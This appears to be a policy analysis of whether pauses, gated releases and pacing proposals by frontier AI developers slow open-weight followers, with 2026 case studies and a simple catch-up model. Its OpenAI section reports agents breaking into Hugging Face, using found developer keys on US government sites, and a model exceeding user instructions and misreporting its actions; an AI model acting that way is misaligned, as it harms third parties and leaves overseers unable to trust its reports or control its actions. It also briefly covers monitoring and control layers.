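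Meta needed a great deal of computing power to train Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta used nearly 31 million chip-hours, which would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, an amount few companies that publish weights could have paid.

The 497 days in the table overstate how long open-weight models took to match the original GPT-4, because Llama 3.1 405B was stronger than that model. Raschka found that a closed model had first reached Llama's score only 71 days earlier, which is when GPT-4o was released. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, which is a better estimate.

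OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning that o1 writes before it answers, partly because it did not want competitors to train on the full text. But it had also announced that it used large-scale reinforcement learning, and had published charts showing that scores rose with more of this training and with longer reasoning, so competitors knew which methods to pursue. DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model 69 days after the release of o1-preview, and published R1's weights two months later.

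R1 was also cheap to train by frontier standards. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that post-training took relatively little compute. DeepSeek says the reinforcement learning cost about $294,000 and the base model's final training run about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments.

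Open-weight developers did not take longer to match models whose developers disclosed less. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail, and an open-weight match took two years. It disclosed far less about GPT-4 and o1, and the matches came sooner. The time to a match seems to have depended more on how many organisations were able and willing to pay for a comparable training run than on secrecy.

### Claude Mythos

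Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers could not test it against their own defences first, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations got access through Project Glasswing. Amazon's cloud service offered the model only to approved customers and gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

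In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) supported the decision to limit access to the model. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Willison expected another developer to have such a model before long.

The strictest limits lasted 63 days, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners on 9 June. The website mythos.one, which tracks the models, reports that Fable 5 routes high-risk requests to Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards in some fields. It also reports that Anthropic backed Project Glasswing with $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales, though it has not said what they would have been worth.

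OpenAI, another closed developer, caught up much faster than any open-weight developer. It released GPT-5.5 later in April, and AISI counted both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed public access to this level of capability by only a few weeks, although GPT-5.5 came with safeguards that would not remain in place on a downloaded model.

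Open-weight models took until the autumn to catch up. Aspen Digital reports that the security company XBOW thought GLM-5.2, released in June, came about six months too late to count as another Mythos. A month later, Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in joint tests by CAISI and AISI, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but was still well behind the strongest closed models. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for its own GLM-5.3, so open-weight models were improving quickly.

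According to AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks. An open-weight model thus matched Mythos in attacking networks from the inside 211 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and 148 days after Mythos 5. Anthropic's main concern had been the discovery of unknown flaws in widely used software. That is a different skill, and AISI's comparison does not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched Mythos at it.

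The case is also a weak test of whether limited access slows followers. Moonshot could not easily train on Mythos Preview's answers, but from June anyone who got around Anthropic's restrictions on Chinese customers could use Fable 5, a closely related model. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro more than four months after Fable 5 came out.

### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled GPT-6.1

OpenAI held back several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for some weeks because the US government was worried about the model's cyber capabilities. OpenAI released the model in July, and that month it also halted development of its models after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

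In August, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its testing and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later, it paused some frontier training to move resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Days before that pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September, OpenAI decided to limit access to Astra's advanced cyber features (Forlini, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, 2026).

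Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case they found developer keys and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models within hours and said it expected to pause again as AI develops. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) counts this as the second halt in three months, after one in July.

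Three days after that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI announced it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the model had acted beyond users' instructions in tests and did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent in completing tasks. Some outlets called the decision a cancellation, but *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called it a delay.

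Outsiders never tested GPT-6.1, so nobody can say when an open-weight model matched it. But OpenAI's decision to hold it back did affect how the company compared with open-weight developers. Franzen reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 25 days after the decision and scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous version. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 on schedule, Moonshot might have had a stronger model to beat.

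Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in total. Parrack argues that OpenAI might have avoided some of these setbacks by moving at a steadier pace, and been no slower overall. If so, OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence of how much restraint slows a developer, because a company that planned its slowdown might lose less time.

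The companies' motives are also open to doubt. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists several explanations that circulated in August. The leading developers might have wanted to cut spending before going public, run short of computing power, or hoped for rules that would keep out competitors. Siegler also takes seriously the possibility that their models' abilities frightened them. Knowing the motive would help predict whether a company will hold back again, but the effect on open-weight developers would be the same whatever the motive.

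### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic's delay is the clearest example of a leading developer slowing its training when no failure had forced it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security around the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision.

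*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same passage, he says their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of such a lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors.

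It is too early to see any effect on open-weight models. The model that Anthropic delayed would not be finished yet even without the delay, so followers have so far lost nothing they could have copied or studied. The announcement covers only pretraining, and post-training on existing base models can still bring large gains. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the highest-scoring public model on Raschka's scale in early December, while the delay was in force.

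### What open-weight developers released in the same months

Strong open-weight models came out throughout this period.

| Month in 2026 | Restraint by leading developers | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 |
| July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after a delay and halts development for a time | Kimi K3 |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and slows Astra's release | GLM-5.3 |
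| September | OpenAI pauses training again and holds back GPT-6.1 | |
| October | | Kimi K3.1 Pro launched, without weights |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining delay begins | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
| December | Anthropic's delay continues | Amazon Ergo |

OpenAI's pauses did not slow the public frontier. On Raschka's scale, the frontier rose about twice as fast between September and early December as it had over the summer, because Anthropic kept releasing stronger models. The pauses therefore do not seem to explain why Moonshot's lag on the same scale shrank between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo was much further behind, which also suggests that catching up was not easy.

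OpenAI's autumn pauses could hardly have affected these releases, because Z.ai and Moonshot made GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro from base models they had finished before the pauses. If a pause by the leading developers slows their followers, the effect should show up only months later, when the followers run out of new methods and model outputs to learn from.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking material in the model's training data before publishing the weights. This probably made the model less dangerous, but it still did as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Skills in programming and long tasks carry over to hacking, so a developer cannot easily remove hacking skills and keep the others.

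### Meta's retreat from open weights

Meta was the leading open-weight developer until 2024, so its change of policy shows what happens when such a developer holds back. In July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* alongside Llama 3.1. He argued that open models protect users' privacy, become safer because many people examine them, and improve through other developers' work.

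A year later Zuckerberg wrote that very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta also had commercial reasons to reconsider, since Llama 4 had disappointed many developers in April 2025. Epoch AI describes reports that Meta considered abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest open-weight model, in favour of a closed one, and that it planned to keep the weights of its next generation private. The retreat was only partial. In April 2026 Meta said that it would "eventually" offer open versions, and by October Lambert could list the licence terms of one, Muse Spark Open.

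Chinese companies took Meta's place. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has eight entries for 2023 and 2024, and four are Meta's. It has ten entries for 2025 and 2026, up to August, and none is from Meta. Nine are from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. The other is OpenAI's gpt-oss, released in August 2025.

The change had begun before Meta drew back. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, while Meta was still committed to open weights. R1's success persuaded other companies to follow. Baidu, which had defended closed models, released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. Meta therefore lost its position because of competition as well as its own retreat.

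Meta's retreat may still have slowed open-weight models somewhat, because the companies that replaced it had far less computing power. On Epoch AI's index, Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in July 2024, while Kimi K2.5 was almost six months behind in January 2026. But closed developers also made rapid progress with reasoning models over those 18 months, so it is impossible to tell how much closer an open-weight model from Meta would have come.

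OpenAI held back gpt-oss only temporarily. In July 2025 it postponed the release for extra safety tests without setting a new date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025), Aidan Clark, OpenAI's head of research, explained that a model with published weights "can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the weights the following month. By then Moonshot had published Kimi K2 and Z.ai had published GLM-4.5, both strong new open-weight models, so users did not have to wait for OpenAI.

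### Falling costs, rising investment and forgotten cases

Followers would eventually have caught up with most of these models even if the leading developers' decisions had made no difference, because training a model of a given strength keeps getting cheaper. By the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The LLaMA model that beat it on most tests less than three years later had 13 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 7.8 × 10²² operations, about a quarter as many. Chips had also become faster.

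The models that catch up are often also cheaper to use. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on cyber tasks that both models always solved.

Open-weight developers also had much more money in later cases. BLOOM took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations to train, and Llama 3.1 405B, released two years later, took roughly a hundred times as many. Intervals shortened partly because rich companies had entered the field. The secrecy that accompanied a 130-day interval in 2024 might have accompanied a much longer one in 2020, when hardly anyone outside the leading companies could afford to experiment at that scale.

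Another problem is that people remember GPT-2 and DALL-E 2 partly because somebody quickly released an alternative, while cases where nobody did attract less attention. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic had not announced the model, so outsiders did not know there was anything to match. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime, and Anthropic lost the chance to be first.

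The first Claude is also an exception because competitors could see what the other withheld models in these cases could do. They could read about GPT-3, see DALL-E 2's pictures or use o1. A slowdown in training would leave competitors fewer such models to try to match, and one cannot tell from the historical intervals how much that would delay them.

The pauses of 2026 come closer, but they were short and each company acted on its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he thought the companies had yet to use the extra time for serious preventive controls. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. No group of leading developers has yet tried such pacing.

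## How long would a slowdown by the leaders delay open-weight models?

Even if the leading developers stopped completely, open-weight models would probably reach today's frontier within about a year. Stopping would have more effect on capabilities that no model has yet, which could arrive months or years later. The delay depends mainly on how much open-weight developers rely on the leaders, which nobody has measured well.

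### A simple model

A small model can show how the delay depends on this reliance. It is an illustration, not a forecast. It treats open-weight progress as the sum of two parts:

open-weight progress per year = a + bG

G is the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Open-weight developers would make *a* points of progress a year on their own. They gain another bG points a year by following the leaders, for example by training on a leading model's answers or pursuing a result that a leader has shown to be possible. Following adds more when the gap is wider, because there is more to copy, and it adds nothing once the gap closes.

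tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities in a similar way, into homegrown and US-derived. They argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed, rather than how large it is now. Their division differs slightly from the model's. They count smuggled chips as US-derived, but those chips would keep working after the leaders stopped, so in the model they belong in *a*.

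The starting values are Epoch AI's averages for early 2026, a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the gap and the lag are both steady, each side gains 8 points every four months, or 24 a year, so a + 8b must equal 24. Many values of *a* and *b* fit, including these:

| Open-weight developers | a | b | Share of today's progress that comes from following |
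|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 | 0 | None |
| Half-dependent | 12 | 1.5 | Half |
| Fully dependent | 0 | 3 | All |

### If the leaders stop

If every leading developer stopped improving its models today, independent developers would still improve theirs by 24 points a year. They would reach today's frontier in four months and be 8 points beyond it after eight months. Both dates would be the same if the leaders had continued.

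Half-dependent developers also start at 24 points a year, but they slow down as they run out of things to copy. When the gap is down to 4 points, they are advancing at 12 + 1.5 × 4 = 18 points a year. The time they need to close an initial gap G₀ is

t = (1/b) × ln((a + bG₀)/a) = (1/1.5) × ln 2 = 0.46 years,

or 5.5 months. From then on they have nobody to follow and advance at half their old speed. They take another eight months to gain the next 8 points, so they reach that level after 13.5 months instead of eight.

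Fully dependent developers get ever closer to the frontier without passing it. Their gap after *t* years is 8e⁻³ᵗ points, or 2.9 points after four months and 0.4 after a year. The difference would soon be too small to detect, because the 90% interval around Kimi K3's score is more than four points wide and the gap would fall to one point in a little over eight months. Even in the case most favourable to restraint, a complete stop would therefore keep only capabilities beyond today's frontier out of open-weight models.

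### If the leaders halve their pace

A partial slowdown is more likely than a complete stop. Ivanov, for example, concluded that OpenAI's proposed cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. The table shows how many months open-weight models would take to reach today's frontier, and a level 8 points above it, if the leaders' pace fell from 24 points a year to 12.

| Open-weight developers | Level | Leaders carry on | Leaders halve their pace | Leaders stop |
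|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Today's frontier | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Independent | 8 points higher | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Half-dependent | Today's frontier | 4 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Half-dependent | 8 points higher | 8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Fully dependent | Today's frontier | 4 | 5.1 | Never |
| Fully dependent | 8 points higher | 8 | 12.2 | Never |

Independent developers would catch up with the leaders after eight months and then overtake them. Half-dependent developers can gain 12 points a year by themselves, the same as the slowed leaders, so every point they gain by following the leaders narrows the gap, which would halve about every five and a half months.

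Only developers that depend fully on the leaders would stay a constant distance behind them. These developers gain 3 points a year for each point of the gap, so they match the leaders' pace of 12 points a year when the gap is 4 points. Their lag would return to four months, but every new capability would arrive later than it would have without the slowdown.

### A slower trend, and a faster one

The long-run average is probably slower than 24 points a year. Ivanov cites an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year for the frontier. Epoch AI's stricter estimate of the lag, six months, implies nearly the same pace, 16 points a year.

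At 16.6 points a year, all the durations in the table become 1.45 times as long. If the leaders stopped, independent developers would need 5.8 months to reach today's frontier and half-dependent developers would need 8. Half-dependent developers would reach the higher level after 19.6 months instead of 11.6, a delay of eight months, compared with five and a half at the faster rate. If the leaders only halved their pace, the delay would be about three months.

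Open-weight models may be improving even more slowly. Ivanov estimates that they gain 13.3 points a year. At that rate, even independent developers would need more than seven months to gain 8 points.

The leaders, however, have recently moved faster than their long-run trend. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter analysis from July, fitted a separate trend to each company. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year if the trend included an estimated score for Claude Mythos Preview, and 18 without it. Z.ai was gaining 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on the index since October 2025 as before. The original 24 points a year may therefore be about right for the fastest leader today, but it looks too high for the companies behind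 it.

The July analysis also extended its trends in a straight line to predict when Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview. The predicted date was late December 2026 for Moonshot, about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced the model, and March 2027 for the overall Chinese trend. This method assumes that following the leaders doesn't affect how fast Chinese developers progress. The forecasts can't show whether restraint works, because the predicted dates would be the same if the leaders had stopped in July.

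### How much depends on following

The model can also be run with other degrees of dependence. If *s* is the share of today's progress that comes from following, and the leaders stop, open-weight models reach today's frontier after

current lag × ln(1/(1 − s)) / s.

The table uses the original pace of 24 points a year and gives all times in months.

| Share from following | Reach today's frontier | Reach 8 points higher | Delay to the higher level |
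|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 4.6 | 9.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 7.4 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| 90% | 10.2 | 50.2 | 42.2 |

The time to reach today's frontier changes little until the share is very high, but the delay in reaching a higher level rises from two months to more than three years as the share increases. The evidence on distillation, staff and published methods does not rule out a share of either 25% or 75%, so on these assumptions a complete stop could delay the higher level by two to fifteen months.

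The newsletter essay *America First* asks whether the United States could slow AI worldwide by slowing only its own companies. It argues that this might work if Chinese progress depends on American models, but calls this speculation. It proposes measuring what proportion of each non-US developer's release derives from the public capabilities of American models. Nobody publishes this proportion, which is close to *s*.

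Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident. They work at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and policy proposals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they count a slowdown in China among the benefits of restraining American companies, because Chinese developers would have less capable models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. That is a good reason to think *s* is above zero, but they do not estimate how far above.

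Followers would also still have untried methods and collected but unused answers when the gap closed. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed a closed model's capabilities, others can freely distil from that developer's model. Copying could therefore keep spreading among followers after the leaders had stopped, and the effects of restraint would appear later than the model predicts.

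### After a temporary slowdown

A real slowdown would probably be temporary. Suppose the leaders stop for three months and then resume at 24 points a year, and open-weight developers are half-dependent. When the pause ends, open-weight models are about one point below where they would have been, a delay of half a month. The delay then grows because the leaders' new models keep arriving three months late. Six months after the pause ends, the delay is 1.8 months, and after a year it is 2.4 months.

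Someone who checked at the end of the pause would conclude that it had achieved almost nothing. The same would be true of the short pauses of 2026, whose effect on open-weight models, if any, may not be visible until well into 2027.

This calculation assumes that the leaders resume from where they stopped, but they might jump ahead. During a slowdown they would still receive the chips they had ordered, and they could use them all for training as soon as it ended. Computing power that is available for training but not used for it is called a **compute overhang**.

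The size of the overhang depends on how the leaders slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from capabilities research to other work, mostly serving customers. In their example, the share used for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 with a 15% cap on that share would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster.

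The chips would stay in the company's data centres throughout. If the company returned to its old allocation, the computing power for capabilities research would immediately more than triple. If its stock of chips had doubled in the meantime, it would increase almost sevenfold.

It is uncertain how much lost time the leaders could recover this way. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a doubling is worth about four to seven months. A company that stopped training for a year while its computing power doubled could then recover a third to a little over half of the lost time fairly quickly. It could not recover all of it, because it would have missed a year of experiments and a new training run takes months.

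A jump by the leaders would also give open-weight developers something new to follow. If the leaders jumped straight to the level they would have reached without the three-month pause, the half-month delay to open-weight models would shrink to almost nothing over the next year. How the leaders speed up again therefore matters almost as much as how they slow down.

An overhang also costs money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to fund computing power in stages and see the returns from each stage before paying for the next. If restraint reduced the leaders' revenue for long, investors might fund fewer new chips, and the overhang would be smaller.

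### Progress that followers cannot see

Leading developers use their own models, including unreleased ones, for research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much this speeds up the company's work. The outside researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

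The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

People disagree about where the acceleration is heading. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to be twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. JS Denain of Epoch AI, in Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, did not think the companies' published data were strong evidence that self-sustaining acceleration was imminent. He was speaking in September, before METR's assessment came out. Research could also double in speed without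 becoming self-sustaining.

*America First* notes that companies can slow the release of new capabilities without slowing much internally. Open-weight developers can follow only what they can see, so if the leaders released nothing new, those developers would slow down about as much as if the leaders had stopped their research. Half-dependent developers would reach today's public frontier after 5.5 months. If the leaders had continued in private at 24 points a year, they would then be 11 points ahead of those developers.

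Lifland and colleagues suggest a rule that would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This would reduce how much each model helps develop the next. Ordinary limits on release don't have this effect because the leaders can still use their unreleased models for research.

Open-weight developers get help from their models too. According to the July newsletter analysis, Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run. Better kernels reduce the chip time that experiments need. In the model, *a* would then rise as open-weight models improved, even if the leaders had stopped.

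### Where the customers go

A slowdown could also send customers to open-weight models, whose developers could spend the extra revenue on research. This would also raise *a*. The risk is greatest if the leaders withhold their newest models, because customers who want something better than last year's models would have a reason to look elsewhere.

Using more computing power to serve customers could have the opposite effect. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. With that extra capacity, a company could cut prices or offer longer use of its existing models, making it harder for open-weight developers to compete on cost. Two slowdowns that delay the frontier equally could therefore leave open-weight developers with very different budgets.

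### The American advantage in computing power

The model also leaves out the growth in followers' own computing power. If *a* starts at 12 points a year and rises by 41% annually as half-dependent developers buy more chips, open-weight models would reach 8 points above today's frontier about 11.5 months after the leaders stopped, rather than 13.5.

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the length of the delay depends largely on how China's computing power compares with that of the United States. Estimates of the American advantage vary.

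- RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of computing capacity and China 12%, a ratio of more than six to one.
- Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang from November 2026, puts the ratio at about seven to one and the American lead at six to nine months.
- Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, uses nine to one.

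Ratios this large should mean a lead of roughly ten months to two years by Astral Codex Ten's rule. Wang's estimate of the actual lead is shorter than most of that range. Chinese developers could have shortened the lead by following the leaders, but also by inventing efficient methods themselves.

Parrack asks whether the United States can slow down without losing to China, assuming that a slowdown is a good idea on safety grounds and considering only national security. Parrack concludes that this looks possible because the real American advantage is a lead of several years in computing power, not a few months in research.

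The argument depends on how much more computing power speeds up research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, a much smaller gap than the ninefold one between the two countries. Doubling the number of chips does not double the speed of research, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack therefore estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. On this estimate, research speed grows with roughly the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is 1.87.

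On these numbers, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead used twice as much computing power for research as its counterpart, it would still extend its lead, because by the square-root rule its research would be about 1.4 times as fast.

Parrack adds that the United States could run far more copies of its models. If it has nine units of computing power and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to one. American companies could then run several AI defenders for every attacker, even if Chinese models were just as good.

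This would reassure a government worried about falling behind, but it is less reassuring for someone worried about open-weight models, because an advantage in research speed does not delay Chinese releases. The national ratio also does not cover American open-weight developers such as Nvidia, which have access to American chips and could catch up while the leaders held back.

One of three objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs separate. In an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, China gathered 10% of the world's advanced computing power in a single national effort. The leading American company would have 15% to 20%. That is only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's project, so by the square-root rule the company would do research just 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. A single company could not slow down much before it lost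 this advantage.

Another objection is that export controls on chips might fail during the slowdown. If Chinese labs tripled their computing power while American labs' stayed the same, a 3.5-fold advantage would fall to less than 1.2-fold, and the difference in research speed would almost disappear. Parrack warns that stolen weights or algorithms could erase much of the American lead overnight, and counts the time to improve security as a reason for pacing.

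The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Leading developers cannot see their competitors' unreleased models, and benchmark scores are too imprecise to show when a gap of a few points has closed. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that a developer that has caught up is better placed to overtake the leaders later.

If American and Chinese models had become equally capable, the leaders could use their spare computing power to pull ahead again. If Chinese developers advanced 12 points a year, an American lab moving 1.9 times as fast would gain almost 11 points on them annually and rebuild an 8-point lead in about nine months. That estimate assumes the American lab notices in time that Chinese models have caught up, and that both sides' models help equally with research. If China's models were better by then, they would speed up Chinese research more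 than American models sped up American research, and the American lab would need longer to recover or might never recover.

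## Would a voluntary slowdown hold, and who would stay outside it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could probably keep to a voluntary slowdown for some months if each could see what the others were training. Their leaders all spoke in favour of one in 2026, but no group of companies has signed a limit on how fast its members train models. The Chinese companies behind the strongest open-weight models did not sign the one existing agreement, and Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would leave them free to catch up.

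### What the companies have proposed and signed

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, it had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but the letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down.

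Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, followed in September with a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

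Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The other steps depend on competitors and governments. Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if it were spent on alignment. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

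Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term President Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. None of these layers limits how fast a company may train. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that companies were "accepting responsibility".

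In November, Amodei outlined five principles for US legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 days, before a company could use a new model to train its successor. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60 days only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises the argument that using a powerful model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a company that considers a model too risky to sell should not use it for research either. The change would also help open-weight developers, because the leaders could no longer build several generations in private and followers could learn from each new model's answers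 before its successor existed.

The table includes OpenAI's proposal to cap perplexity, also from November.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | To what | Who checks | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Asks for government support | Nobody | Free to catch up, in Amodei's preferred version |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic, and others if they agree | Outside evaluators, then common limits | Embedded evaluators | Chinese ones only if governments reach an agreement |
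| White House accord, September | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Controls and audits | Outside auditors and company boards | Meta and Nvidia signed, no Chinese company did |
| OpenAI's perplexity cap, November | Developers that adopt it | A limit on how good base models may get | Not specified | Only if they adopt it |
| Amodei's five principles, November | Frontier developers, if Congress passes a law | Testing, waiting periods and pacing | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Only those near the frontier |

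Anthropic does not intend its version of pacing to slow open-weight models directly. In a post on X, Amodei wrote that it would slow the very best models "while not constraining those who are catching up", and that this would help challengers, including open-weight ones. Pacing could therefore delay open-weight models only by leaving their developers less to take from the leaders.

### OpenAI's perplexity cap

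The perplexity cap is the most specific of these proposals. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to train past it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One way to meet that condition would be to find a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as developers do today. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting transformative new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. In natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

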